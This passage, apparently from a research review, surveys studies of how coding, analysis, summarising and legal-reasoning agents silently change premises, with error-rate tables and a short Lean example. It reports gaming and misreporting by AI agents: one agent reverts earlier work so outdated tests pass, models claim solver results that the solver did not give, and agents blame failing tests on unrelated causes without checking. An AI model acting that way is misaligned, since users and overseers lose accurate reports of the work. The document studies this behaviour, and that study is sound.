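The researchers also read 50 of the false definitions that Opus had accepted. In 62% of these, Opus had noticed or engaged with the problem, then decided that the definition was acceptable. Sometimes that may have been reasonable. For example, one deletion removed "between the user and the system" from a definition of "conversational", but most readers would understand the term without that phrase. The models also had to judge from memory, with no brief or original for comparison, and Ejaz and colleagues used only one wording of the question. A reviewer with the standard at hand might do much better.

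### Reviewers inside a team of agents

Some coding systems use several AI agents, with one planning, another writing the code and a third reviewing it. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (Bai, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) studied seven systems, four of them with several agents, on tasks that involved making code secure. It examined 1,030 runs and confirmed 170 silent failures, in which the code passed the available functional tests but was insecure.

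Of the 170 failures, 82 (48.2%) were omissions, in which the agent left out a protection that the task called for or kept the unsafe part. In 52 cases (30.6%), the repair introduced a new weakness. In the other 36 (21.2%), the agent added a protection that didn't fully work. Bai and colleagues chose some tasks to find particular patterns, so 170 in 1,030 isn't an estimate of how often such failures happen. The 170 cases cover silent defects in general, though some of the omissions also changed a premise.

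In one such case, the planning agent left out a security requirement when it divided the task into steps, and the coding agent followed the plan. The reviewing agent checked the code against the plan instead of the original task, so it missed the omission and approved the code.

Reviewing agents rarely flagged the problem in the confirmed cases. However, the researchers looked for failures in the finished code, which excludes any that a reviewer caught and the team fixed, so the result can't show how often reviewing agents fail. All seven systems also ran on the same small model from 2024. AI reviewers also did poorly in the BOBA experiment, where they barely beat chance.

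On 26 tasks, at least three of the seven systems left the same type of weakness, and these make up 107 of the 170 cases. The shared model may explain this, but so may the shared instructions and tasks. Either way, another agent with the same model and plan isn't an independent check.

### When several models help

A second reviewer helps only if it catches something the first one misses. If two reviewers each miss 30% of errors and their misses are unrelated, 9% of errors will get past both. If they always miss the same errors, 30% will still get through.

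Litvak's results show both effects. Running the same model three times found no additional errors, as expected if the model misses the same errors each time. Combining different general-purpose models raised the total to 91. But Litvak counted an error as caught if any system found it, and the 11 listed systems made 3,641 comments on ten papers. Someone would have to read those comments, though many must be duplicates.

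Organisations often avoid that work by letting the models vote. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on questions such as whether one sentence follows from another. The right answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. Kohli estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth with a standard formula:

effective votes = *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

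Here *k* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges count as nine votes if *r* is 0 and as one vote if *r* is 1. On the main set of questions, *r* was 0.391, so the nine judges counted as 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes.

The nine judges agreed unanimously on 319 of 1,000 questions and were right on 90.9% of those. Independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right more than 99.9% of the time when they all agreed. Unanimity is still evidence, but about one unanimous answer in 11 was wrong, and the vote doesn't show which one. On two further sets of questions, the best single judge beat the panel.

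Errors also coincide because some questions are hard for everyone. Kohli found that difficulty explained only a small part of the panel's shortfall on the main set. But *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) reports that all 32 of its judges disagreed with the human answer on 38 questions in one set, and cautions that difficulty could contribute to such clusters. A judge that disagrees with most people also isn't always wrong.

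Panels do better in some settings. *SynthAVE* (2026) used a panel of 21 judges, each a different combination of model and prompt, to check product labels for online shops. The 21 judges were worth only about 2.6 independent votes, but the panel still beat every individual judge. Errors correlated at 0.53 between judges from the same model family and at 0.34 between judges from different families, so adding a model from another family helps more than adding a new prompt for the same model.

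Whether tests and AI reviewers catch a changed premise depends heavily on whether the brief settles the matter. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 people write the same program independently. In the repeat, coding agents wrote 48 versions, using various models and three programming languages. On a million test inputs, two or more versions failed together 429 times, against about 115 expected if their failures had been unrelated. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Voting among three versions still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

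If the tool-hire brief includes the words "including the last day" and one of three models misses them, a majority vote will probably correct the error. But if the brief gives only "from the 1st to the 5th", all three models may produce the same reading. Their agreement would show that this reading is common, but not that the shop uses it.

### What automated review catches

Automated review is cheap enough to use even when it misses many errors. In Litvak's test, GPT-5.5 cost about 30 cents per paper, or four cents for each planted error it caught. Refine.ink, a commercial service, cost about $50 per paper and caught fewer errors in total, but it added more to the combined result than any other system.

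The results extend beyond psychology. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) reports a test in which the best setup found 71.6% of the errors planted across eight subject areas. In a separate test on machine-learning papers, the best system picked the stronger of two papers 83% of the time, with strength measured by signs such as citations and acceptance. Human reviewers miss errors too, and neither study compared the systems with people on the same planted errors.

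AI reviewers are particularly good at noticing a word that doesn't belong. Even Opus, the most lenient model in the definitions study, rejected 83% of the definitions with replaced words. AI reviewers are therefore more likely to flag a swapped term in a contract or specification than a missing condition, although most of these models would often flag a correct term too.

Tests that a model writes for its own code also catch some of its mistakes. *Coding Triangle* (2025) found that models' solutions passed the models' own tests up to 40 percentage points more often than the official tests, but still failed some of their own. The tests improve when the model writes them without seeing the code. Zhao and colleagues had models first describe what a function was meant to do and then write tests from the description alone. This took one extra request to the model and raised the average number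 of buggy functions whose bug was exposed by at least one test from 45 to 73 out of 318. When the models saw the code along with the description, their tests exposed the bug in only 52.

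## How the error spreads through software work

Suppose the support firm asks a coding agent for a program that counts its customers, and the agent counts all 10,000 accounts. Over the next month the firm asks for a page showing revenue per customer, a report on support costs and a new forecast. Reusing existing code is good practice, so the agent has each new program call the old one, and all three use the wrong count. Their results are therefore consistent with each other, which makes the count look more reliable than it is.

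### Errors that multiply and errors that arrive together

When the steps of a job fail independently, their success rates multiply. If each step has a 3% chance of going wrong, a 20-step job succeeds 0.97²⁰, or 54%, of the time. At 6% per step, it succeeds 0.94²⁰, or 29%, of the time. Long jobs therefore need very low failure rates per step. But independent errors are scattered, so someone who compares two results may see that they disagree.

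Errors from a shared premise arrive together. The table compares ten reports that each have a 5% chance of being wrong.

| | Ten separate sources of error | One shared premise |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of wrong reports | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance that none is wrong | 60% | 95% |
| Chance that all ten are wrong | About 1 in 10 trillion | 5% |

The average number of correct reports is the same, and the shared premise makes ten correct reports more likely. But when that premise is wrong, there is no correct report to contradict the others.

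This is also why their agreement is no evidence that they are right. Suppose two analysts count the customers separately, each with a 5% chance of error, and there is only one plausible wrong answer. Both are right 90.25% of the time and both are wrong 0.25% of the time. If they agree, the chance that they are wrong is 0.25 ÷ 90.5, or about 0.3%, so the second count greatly reduces the chance of error. If both analysts take the number from the same program, which also has a 5% chance of error, they agree whether or not it is right, and the chance of error stays at 5% however many more reports take the number from that program.

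### Twenty requests in a row

Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, tested what happens when coding agents keep building on their own work. They turned the histories of 140 open-source Python projects into 280 chains of 20 requests. Each request is for a change that the project's developers once made, and hidden tests check the result. The agent gets each request in a new conversation, along with the code it left after the previous request. It reports when it is done, and nobody tells it whether the hidden tests passed. A chain is complete if the final code passes all the hidden tests.

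Ten agents completed an average of 51% of the chains, with results ranging from 39.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 66.7% for Claude Opus 5.5. When they got requests one at a time, they completed 95% on average.

The fall from 95% to 51% is smaller than multiplication alone predicts, since 0.95²⁰ is 36%. The 51% is higher because it includes chains in which the agents broke something and later repaired it. Only 39% of attempts went through all 20 requests without a mistake, which is close to the prediction. Cuadron and Gupta also checked this for each model. An agent with no mistakes so far made its first one on roughly 3% to 6% of requests, and this rate didn't fall as the chain went on. Compounding this rate over 20 requests predicted each model's share of flawless chains to within three percentage points, so treating the errors as independent fits the data well up to the first mistake.

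Within the chains, agents completed between 66% and 84% of requests, depending on the model. This isn't comparable with the 95%, because a request counts as incomplete if a test from an earlier request is still failing. Across 55,545 requests, all tests passed on 73%. On another 18%, the only failures were old ones, and on the other 9%, something new failed. So most of the incomplete requests were due to old mistakes that stayed in the code, and the agents didn't become much worse at new work. Of the tests that failed at some point in a chain, only 27% ever passed again.

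Different models also tended to fail on the same requests. When two models both failed somewhere in a chain, their first failures were on the same request 45% of the time, compared with about 5% if the positions had been unrelated. All ten models failed on 44 of the chains at the first attempt, while independent failures would have produced fewer than one such chain. So adding a second model helps less than it seems to, as with the panels of AI judges.

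Most of the projects are small, with a median of 424 lines of code at the start. Larger projects might give mistakes more places to spread, but they usually also have more tests. AI models wrote the request descriptions based on the hidden tests.

### What an unnoticed mistake does to the next request

Cuadron and Gupta investigated why old mistakes matter by giving agents the same kind of request on top of three kinds of existing code: the human developers' code, the agent's code that had passed every hidden test, and the agent's code that contained a mistake nobody had pointed out.

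Who wrote the existing code made little difference to whether the agent succeeded at the next request. Across 11 models, the success rate was on average one percentage point lower on the agent's own verified code than on the developers' code, and the largest gap was 3.6 points. The comparison leaves out many difficult cases because it only covers points in a project where the agent had passed every earlier request, with retries. For each model, between 40 and 64 of the 140 projects had no such point.

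An unnoticed mistake had a much larger effect. For the five models in this experiment, the next request failed about 18 percentage points more often after a mistake than after verified work, counting only the tests of the new request and not those that were already failing. Part of the gap is because requests that follow a mistake tend to be harder, so three of the models also attempted the same requests on the developers' code.

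| Model | Failure rate after an unnoticed mistake | Failure rate on the developers' code | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 21.8% | 13.1% | 8.7 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 28.5% | 13.5% | 15.0 points |
| Kimi K3 | 25.0% | 5.6% | 19.4 points |

These 9 to 19 points are the best available estimate of how much a single mistake damages the next piece of work. The true difference could be zero for Fable 5, but it is clearly above zero for the other two.

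For two of the three models, the gap was at least as wide when the next request didn't touch the code from the failed one. This is puzzling, because the gap should have shrunk if mistakes spread only where an agent edits the same lines again. New code can call a broken function without changing it, which may explain the result. The margins of error are also large, because there were few requests that didn't touch the earlier code.

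Mistakes also accumulate. New requests failed 8% to 12% of the time when the code had no unfixed mistakes, 28% to 39% when it had two, and 67% to 92% when it had five or more. The mistakes probably didn't cause all of that rise, because chains with five unfixed mistakes were already going badly for other reasons.

*ChainSWE* (2026) separates the two explanations in a similar way, using a series of bugs in one project. If an agent can fix a later bug on top of the correct earlier fixes but not on top of its own, its earlier fixes caused the failure. Agents were much more likely to have left out something the later fix needed than to have overwritten working code. Giving them more of the earlier conversation rarely helped, because the errors were already in the code.

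*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) describes an omission of this kind that stayed hidden. An agent had to make parse_crontab, a library that reads schedules for automatic jobs, work under Python 3. The human developers had done this with an alias, a substitute name that works throughout the module. The agent repaired only the places that the tests exercised, and the tests passed. Code added later from the project's history relied on the alias. When the researchers then asked the agent to make the library accept "sun" as the end of a range of weekdays, eight of ten tests failed, in code that had nothing to do with weekdays. In its first change, the agent had narrowed the task from "make this module work" to "make the tested parts work", and nobody could have seen that from the test results at the time.

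### Why the agents carry on

The agents in BOBA ran tests before 97% of their submissions, but a passing run gave almost no indication of whether a submission was sound. After a passing run, 8.3% of submissions contained a new mistake in the requested behaviour or broke earlier work, compared with 8.6% of all submissions. As with the tool-hire bill, an agent's own tests can be based on the same misreading of the request as its work.

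Existing tests can also mislead an agent. In one chain, an earlier request had removed a colon from the program's output, but two old tests that the agent could see still required it. Claude Fable 5 confirmed that these tests had been failing before it started, then put the colon back "so all tests pass". This undid work from two earlier requests. The agent had treated outdated tests as the requirement, and its final message correctly reported that all 87 tests passed. The error disappeared three requests later.

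A second agent may not catch such mistakes. Cuadron and Gupta had each of the ten models review 1,090 wrong pieces of work, each paired with a correct answer to the same request by the same author. The reviewers didn't know who the author was, but they could run the code and write their own tests. On average they were right 53% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

The Claude, GLM and Kimi models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong work. The three GPT models accepted 40% to 55% of it, but they also rejected 41% to 58% of the correct work. When the mistakes were their own, the GPT models accepted more of them, 68% to 82%.

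Claude Opus 5.5 was the best reviewer. It accepted 77.0% of the wrong work and rejected 7.8% of the correct work, so when half the work is wrong, about three-quarters of its rejections are justified. In an actual chain, where new failures occur on only about 9% of requests, roughly one rejection in five would be justified, and the reviewer would still miss most of the failures. The wrong work in this experiment had already passed its author's own tests, which made its errors harder to catch than those in a random sample of bad code, but reviewers have to catch such errors in practice too.

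### What one message can repair

Cuadron and Gupta then tested how much an external check would help. If any of the chain's hidden tests failed after a request, the agent got a message saying only that verification had failed, and one chance to repair the work in a new conversation. This raised the average share of completed chains from 51% to 59%.

The gain ranged from 1 point for GPT-5.6 to 22 points for GLM-5.3, and for three of the ten models it was small enough to be due to chance. With repairs, the share of chains in which something that had worked stopped working rose by 3 to 9 points, probably because an agent in a new conversation has to relearn the code before it can fix it. Repairs also added 47 to 294 model calls per chain.

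In a separate experiment with five models, agents got the same message after a mistake but could continue the original conversation. They repaired between 29% and 45% of the mistakes in one round. The next request failed 3% to 12% of the time on repaired code, about as often as on code that had never been wrong, and 23% to 31% of the time on code the agent hadn't managed to repair. Agents probably repaired the easier mistakes, so the repair may not account for the whole difference.

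Telling the agent which tests failed worked better than repeating that something was wrong. For GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3, it raised the repair rate from about 30% to 46%. Repeating the general message took roughly three rounds to reach that rate, and more than 40% of the mistakes remained after eight rounds. The name of a failing test may show the agent which part of its reading of the request is wrong. Without that information, an agent that still assumes its reading is correct has little reason to look in the right place.

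False alarms did little harm in the original conversation. When the researchers also rejected one in ten correct submissions, completion fell by at most two points, but rejecting half of them erased most of the gain. False alarms were riskier in new conversations, where up to 11% of the unnecessary repairs broke something that had worked.

These results measure how useful a correct verdict is, but they don't show how to get one. The verdict came from hidden tests that already contained the right premises. Running such a test cost about a tenth of a cent, but someone first had to know what to test for. The firm with 10,000 "customers" in its programs can't have such a test, because with one it wouldn't have the problem.

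### Extending a single feature

Requests to the same project may have little to do with each other, but in *FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) every request extends the same feature. One example starts with a command that runs a task, then adds one that runs the task and waits for the result, then allows files as input. The benchmark has 73 such features, with 2 to 10 stages each, in four programming languages. The agent works in one continuous conversation, so it can in principle remember everything it has done, but it never learns whether a stage passed the hidden tests.

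Ten agents passed the first stage 62.7% of the time, but the whole feature worked at the end in only 28.5% of runs. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of them, fell from 83.6% to 49.3%. Much of the drop again comes from multiplying the pass rates of successive stages. Agents that had passed every earlier stage passed the next one 70.1% of the time. For a two-stage feature, this gives an expected success rate of 0.627 × 0.701, or 44%, almost exactly the actual rate of 44.4%.

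Agents got the new behaviour right in 70.2% of stages that followed a passed stage and 22.6% of those that followed a failed one. Weaker agents and harder features could cause this gap even if no errors spread. When the researchers compared agents on the same stage of the same feature, the rates were still 72.6% and 29.0%, so task difficulty doesn't explain the gap, but differences between agents still might.

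Wang, Wu and colleagues also traced 47.1% of the failed later stages entirely to errors from earlier stages, and another 25.9% partly to such errors. The effect is larger than in BOBA, as one would expect when each stage depends directly on the one before.

In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure, the agent did not notice the earlier error. It noticed the error in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of those. This suggests detection is the main difficulty, although the errors that agents noticed may have been easier to repair. Of 525 runs with at least one failed stage, only 14 ended with a working feature.

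Agents also tended to explain away the warnings they did get. When their own final tests failed, they blamed an unrelated or older problem in 321 of 367 cases. They had checked that explanation in only 23 cases, by running the same test on the code they started from.

Breaking something that already worked was the most common kind of first mistake in BOBA, but in FeatureArc it happened in only 3.3% of runs where the new behaviour worked. The studies count this differently, but a plausible reason for the gap is that a FeatureArc agent has the earlier requests in its conversation. A BOBA agent has only the code and must guess which parts of it somebody asked for.

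### How many of these errors are changed premises

Neither benchmark was designed to measure changed premises. Cuadron and Gupta state that they measure whether code passes fixed tests, not whether it does what the user intended. Many of the failures are ordinary cases of broken or missing behaviour, and the researchers' categories allow only a rough estimate of the rest.

For BOBA, AI judges sorted 4,787 failed requests by cause. The figures below for wrong logic and unreachable code are sums of the published counts.

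| Cause of the failure | Share | Could it be a changed premise? |
|---|---|---|
| Broke behaviour that the request didn't ask to change | 31% | Sometimes |
| Relied on an unverified assumption | 19% | Often |
| Left out part of the request | 18% | Sometimes, but the work may just be unfinished |
| Used the wrong logic | About 14% | Only if the agent misread the request |
| Wrote new code that the program never reaches | About 11% | Rarely |

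In one case, a changed premise broke working behaviour in cleo, a library for building command-line tools. One request asked for three decorators, which are markers that a programmer puts above a function, and for two of them to register the function as a command even when used alone. GPT-5.6 did this correctly. The next request asked for the three decorators to work together on one function, and didn't mention using one alone. The agent, working in a new conversation, saw from the project's history that the decorators were new and concluded that there was "no earlier decorator contract to preserve". It redesigned them so that a decorator used alone no longer registered anything. All 41 visible tests of that part of the program passed, and so did the hidden test for the new request. Two hidden tests from the previous request failed, and they kept failing for the rest of the chain of requests.

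Every step after the agent's conclusion was reasonable. But the agent assumed that nobody had asked for the old behaviour, when someone had asked for it one request earlier. Four other models broke the same two tests on their first attempt, while five kept the old behaviour, so the code contained enough information to avoid the mistake.

The 19% for unverified assumptions is a starting point for an estimate, but it is uncertain. The published counts add up only if a second AI judge had blamed about two-thirds of these cases on the hidden tests or left them unlabelled. Where a test demanded something that the request left open, the agent filled the gap differently from the developers, which is a changed premise as long as the test reflects what they wanted. But if the test contradicted the request, the agent did what it was told and changed no premise. The labels are also rough, since two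 AI judges in an earlier check chose the same cause for only 55% of failures.

FeatureArc reports a narrower group of 239 stages that failed the hidden tests even though the agent had tested every stated criterion, its own tests passed and no earlier failure was in the way. Wrong logic or a misread specification caused 54.4% of these failures. Misreadings account for at most that share, because the category also includes plain programming mistakes. In 34 of a sample of 60 such stages, a current or earlier specification explicitly stated the expected behaviour, so the agent mostly didn't have to guess it.

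Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches*, collected 400 attempts by four open models to solve programming tasks and checked the factual claims in the models' written reasoning, about 191 per attempt. They traced 127 (68%) of the 188 wrong solutions to a false claim about the code or the task. In one case, the agent wrote that the program already handled every e-mail field in a list, when it handled only the first two.

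Most of these false claims were about the existing code. The models were wrong in 13.5% of their claims about how the code behaved and 5.5% of their claims about what the task required. A false belief about the code counts as a changed premise if the term is read broadly. The user intended the work to fit the real program, so the belief qualifies in the same way as the invented rule in the legal memo, though anyone can check it against the code.

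Based on this evidence, a reasonable guess is that about a fifth of the failures in BOBA come from a changed premise about what the developers wanted. The share could be as low as 5% if the disputed tests were unfair, or nearly 40% if most of the omitted requirements were reinterpreted rather than forgotten. Also counting false beliefs about the existing code could raise it to around two-thirds, if the tasks that Wang, Huang and colleagues studied are typical.

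False premises also turn up in successful work. Wang, Huang and colleagues found at least one false claim in 96.7% of the attempts that solved the task. In failed attempts, only about one in 26 false claims led to a defect. For most of them, either the work didn't depend on the claim or the agent corrected itself in time. Searching an agent's reasoning for false statements would therefore produce a long list with very few items that matter.

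### Does late correction cost more?

Software engineers have long believed that a mistake in the requirements is cheap to fix at the start and far more expensive later. The belief goes back to Barry Boehm, who in 1976 and 1981 published cost figures from large projects at companies such as IBM and Bell Labs. In a widely copied version of his figures, a mistake that costs 1 unit to fix while the team is writing the requirements costs 5 during design, 10 during coding and 50 during testing. Boehm's curve shows the cost rising about a hundredfold before delivery for the largest projects, and much less for small ones.

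The claim that defects are harder to fix later in a project has less evidence behind it than its fame suggests. In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) traced nearly every citation back to Boehm's 1981 book or related work. One later table lists nine sources for the effect, but only Boehm's uses data from several real projects, and many of the others are invented examples or exercises. Independent reports are mixed. Engineers at IBM and Toshiba gave late-to-early ratios of more than 100 to 1 for large projects, without publishing the data. A NASA centre found that some less critical defects took 1.2 hours to fix early in a project and 1.5 hours late.

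Menzies and colleagues examined 171 projects from 2006 to 2014 and found no consistent or substantial rise in the time needed to fix a defect. They suggest that modern tools have made changes easier than in the days of punched cards.

Their result may not apply to changed premises. The projects were mostly small, with a typical team of seven, and the data end before delivery. All the teams used a method in which developers inspect their own and each other's work at every stage, which may have caught bad requirements before much depended on them. The data also cover every kind of defect, and about a quarter of the fixes were to comments and messages.

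The usual argument for the effect is that one sentence in a specification can shape hundreds of lines of code. If that's right, the effort needed to fix a mistake depends on how much work relies on it rather than on how old it is. A misspelt message is as easy to fix after a year as after a day. A wrong definition of "customer" is also easy to fix after a year if only one program uses it, but hard to fix after a week if 12 programs use it in different ways. Average repair times could then stay flat even though the premises that much other work relies on become much harder to correct. Menzies and colleagues didn't sort the defects by how much work relied on them, so their data neither support nor rule out this explanation.

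For code written by agents, the evidence is indirect, because none of these studies compares how much work it takes to fix the same mistake early and late. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* suggests that a correction can take little work once someone knows exactly what is wrong. When the researchers corrected a false claim just before the agent handed in its work, the agent fixed the resulting defect in 89.0% of cases, usually with a small change. But correcting all such claims solved only 11.7% of the failed tasks, because other defects remained or the tests missed the corrected behaviour.

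Repair is harder without such precise help. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026), agents were told that their work had failed its checks and could revise it twice, but only 15.4% of the failed stages became fully correct. *SecondChance* (2026), which measures how agents recover from an earlier error, found that the effort required varies widely between models. Including failed attempts, one full recovery took GPT-6.1 Sol 21 calls and the older Llama 3.3 70B 415. Most corrections lasted until the end of the run.

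*Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent* (2026) restates the old belief for agents: a defect can be fixed by editing a paragraph of the specification, but it takes a set of connected code changes once the agent has written the program. The paper argues this from one project, which rebuilt part of a 717,000-line program in three days with $2,430 of model use, and does not measure the difference. The project's one reported change of mind after release required changing only one source file and its tests, because little else depended on that decision.

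If coding agents keep getting cheaper, rewriting the code may become the smaller problem. An agent could probably correct the support firm's customer count in every program within an hour, even a year later, but the firm would already have spent that year with 12 support workers instead of 15.

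## Changed premises in data analysis, summaries, law and mathematics

Code has tests, and someone eventually runs it, but a summary, a contract review or an analysis of past data often has no such check. Researchers have documented changed premises directly in data analysis and mathematics, but in medical summaries they have mostly counted errors of every kind.

### Data analysis: which volume?

In *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 AI agents the same data and the same six questions. The agents all ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Of these, 100 used the model Sonnet 4.6 and 50 used Opus 4.6. The data contained every trade and price quote from 2015 to 2024 for SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index of US shares. Each agent worked alone, wrote its own code and submitted its estimates with a report of 2,000 to 4,000 words.

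One question was "Did daily trading volume change over time?" Ninety agents measured volume in dollars and found that it had grown by about 6.1% a year. The other 60 measured it in shares and found that it had fallen by about 4.6% a year. Both answers can be right because the share price rose. If daily trading goes from 100 shares at $200 to 80 shares at $400, share volume falls by 20% while dollar volume rises by 60%, from $20,000 to $32,000.

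Within each group, the agents almost agreed. The middle half of the estimates spanned 0.25 percentage points in the dollar-volume group and 0.11 in the share-volume group, but 10.69 across all 150 agents. The user would therefore have learned very little by rechecking an agent's calculations.

The question didn't specify how to measure volume. Someone who read an agent's full report could probably tell which measure it had used, but a manager who meant shares and heard only that volume was up 6% a year would be relying on a changed premise.

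Asking again may not reveal the choice either. Half of the Sonnet agents chose dollars and half chose shares, so a second run would expose the disagreement about half the time. Opus chose dollars in 80% of cases. In their follow-up, *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), Gao and Xiao gave the task to 35 agents running OpenAI's Codex models, and 34 of them chose shares. A user who asked Codex ten times would probably get the same answer each time, that volume had fallen.

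A precise question helped the agents agree. The instructions defined the quoted spread as the difference between the lowest price at which someone offers to sell and the highest at which someone offers to buy. All 150 agents found that it had narrowed, and their estimates of the rate were similar. In *Stop Asking AI for Answers*, a commentary on the study, Kowal uses the term "Precise Misread" for a rigorous answer based on an unstated interpretation of a vague question, and says that the agents converged whenever the question left no room for interpretation. But ambiguity is easy to overlook. The instructions also defined the realised spread, roughly what a dealer earns on a trade, but did not specify how to average it over trades. Among the Codex agents, the median estimate was growth of 6.0% a year when every trade counted equally and 2.3% when larger trades counted more.

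An even smaller choice reversed the answer to a question about market efficiency. Many agents measured autocorrelation, which is positive if price rises tend to follow rises, negative if falls tend to follow rises, and zero if past prices don't help predict the next move. If autocorrelation goes from −0.10 to −0.05, it has risen, but its distance from zero has halved. Agents that tracked the distance from zero found a median increase of 1.6% a year, while those that tracked autocorrelation itself found a decrease of 0.6%.

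Two AI reviewers then commented on each report, and the agents revised their work. Across the study, 42% of agents changed a measure, but the spread of the volume estimates stayed at 10.69 points. The agents then saw the five highest-rated reports. Two used dollars, two used shares and one counted trades. Of the 90 agents that had started with dollars, 78 switched to shares, and 41 of the 60 that had started with shares switched to dollars. Gao and Xiao call this "imitation without understanding". That seems fair, since these reports gave an agent no cause to drop a measure it had chosen for a good reason.

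Human analysts disagree too. In *Nonstandard Errors*, 164 research teams tested the same hypotheses on the same data and got widely different results, though peer review narrowed the differences. The teams also underestimated how much their results would differ. Menkveld (2026) compared AI and human estimates in that setting and found that some human estimates fell below −100,000%, while no AI estimates were that extreme. AI analysts may therefore make fewer extreme errors but still disagree about what a question means.

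Nobody acted on the 150 reports, but people do rely on published research. For the follow-up, Gao and Xiao had AI agents rerun ten studies from a leading management journal with other defensible choices, producing 1,755 estimates. The choices most likely to overturn a conclusion were largely absent from the published texts. One paper's conclusion held in 58% of the versions that used its own definition of the outcome and in 2% of those that used an alternative. This shows that a definition can get through peer review without anyone discussing it, even when the conclusion depends on it. Gao and Xiao caution that the results aren't evidence of bad research, because experts can reasonably disagree about the alternatives. Nor is this an example of AI error, since people wrote the papers.

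### Summaries and edited documents

A summary can change a premise by leaving something out, as with the homeowner's burst pipes, or by overgeneralising, which means dropping a limit on a finding. Suppose a study finds that a drug lowered blood pressure in 40 men over 60, and the summary reads "the drug lowers blood pressure". A doctor treating a woman of 30 would assume the finding covers her.

Measured error rates for medical summaries vary too much for any one figure to be typical. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting such studies, gives hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. The rate also depends on whether a study counts sentences or whole summaries. If 1.47% of sentences contain a false statement and the errors are independent, about 26% of 20-sentence summaries contain at least one. The checklist cites a review of 30 studies, only one of which analysed the risk to patients.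 But it also cites a comparison in which AI summaries were as good as those by medical experts in 45% of cases and better in 36%.

Counting false statements misses what a summary leaves out. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* examined summaries of 100 hospital visits by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now very old. The models could write accurate summaries, but they also invented details and omitted clinically relevant ones. The average error had a low potential for harm. Different kinds of error tended to occur in different parts of the summary, so a doctor who learns where to look for invented details may look for omissions in the wrong place.

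A single wrong word in a summary can also become a premise for later care. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* tested AI summaries of reports on removing blood clots from stroke patients' arteries. The four models in that part of the study had hallucination rates of 23% to 25%. In about 45% of the hallucinations, the model got the side of the blood vessel wrong, and in one case it recorded a successful procedure as unsuccessful. Anyone can find these false statements by opening the original report, but a doctor who has only the summary will plan the next treatment from it.

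Repeated editing makes it harder to go back to the original. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) tested 19 models on long series of edits to documents from 52 fields, including crystallography and music notation. After 20 interactions, the best models of the time (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) had corrupted an average of 25% of the content. If the damage had been spread evenly, each interaction would have corrupted only about 1.4% of the content still intact (0.986²⁰ ≈ 0.75). The errors were in fact sparse but severe, so a user who checked a few edits could easily have missed them.

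The 25% covers silent corruption in general, including changed premises. It matters here because each edit starts from the file the previous edit produced. If the third edit deletes "except in winter" from a maintenance schedule, the fourth starts from a year-round schedule, and comparing the fourth version with the third won't reveal the deletion.

### Law: premises the contract doesn't contain

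Lawyers often need to know whether a statement follows from a clause. *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on this with clauses from real non-disclosure agreements. A statement follows from a clause if it must be true whenever the clause is true, and contradicts it if the two can't both be true. Otherwise, the clause leaves the question open.

One clause let the recipient use information "solely for the purpose for which it was disclosed". This doesn't establish that the recipient may use it only for purposes stated in the agreement, because the agreement might not state why the information was disclosed. When the models answered such questions directly, they said that a statement followed when the text left it open in 12% to 30% of all examples, including 20% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

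The researchers applied a strict standard. They ruled that a clause covering information in any form "in which it is disclosed or recorded" doesn't establish that spoken information is covered, though many lawyers would disagree. The rates therefore measure how often models add a premise, even a harmless one, and not how often they would give bad legal advice. Two trained annotators agreed on only 81% of the labels.

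Formal logic is supposed to prevent such additions, but a model can still add premises when it translates text into formulas. In a second test, the models translated each clause and statement into logical formulas, and a program called Z3, which adds no premises of its own, worked out what followed. One clause only required a party to return materials on request, and the question was whether the recipient could keep some of the information afterwards. The model's translation included rules about permissions and about duties that survive the agreement. None of these were in the clause, so even valid conclusions from the formulas rest on rules that the parties never agreed to.

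The researchers had asked the models to write out the assumptions that a contract normally carries, so some additions were expected. Writing the assumptions down also lets a lawyer who can read the formulas object to them. When the models used Z3, they wrongly concluded that an open statement followed in 1% to 13% of examples, far fewer than when they answered directly.

In a third test, each model had to report the solver's result itself. The models often reported that a statement followed from the clause or contradicted it, but when the researchers ran Z3 on the formulas, it showed that the clause left the question open. Wang and colleagues call this "scope laundering". It occurred in 15.3% of cases for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B and 52.5% for Qwen2.5-72B. Excluding translations that produced no usable code, Qwen's rate was 28.6%. A client who reads such an answer assumes that a solver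 has checked it.

The models' own answers nevertheless matched the researchers' labels more often than the real solver's did (83.0% versus 74.5% for Claude). Anyone who chose a method by accuracy alone would pick the one that misreports how it got its answers. The researchers could detect the misreporting by running the solver, but a client who receives only the conclusion can't do that.

### Mathematics: a correct proof of another statement

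Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics so that a computer can check every step of a proof. The checker confirms that the proof establishes the formal statement, but it can't check whether that statement is the one somebody intended.

Take the twin prime conjecture, which holds that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by two, such as 11 and 13. Put another way, for every number *n* there is such a pair above *n*. Suppose someone who writes this in Lean forgets "above *n*":

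```lean
-- Intended: there are infinitely many twin primes
theorem twin_primes : ∀ n : ℕ, ∃ p : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ (p + 2).Prime :=
  fun _ => ⟨3, by norm_num, by norm_num⟩
```

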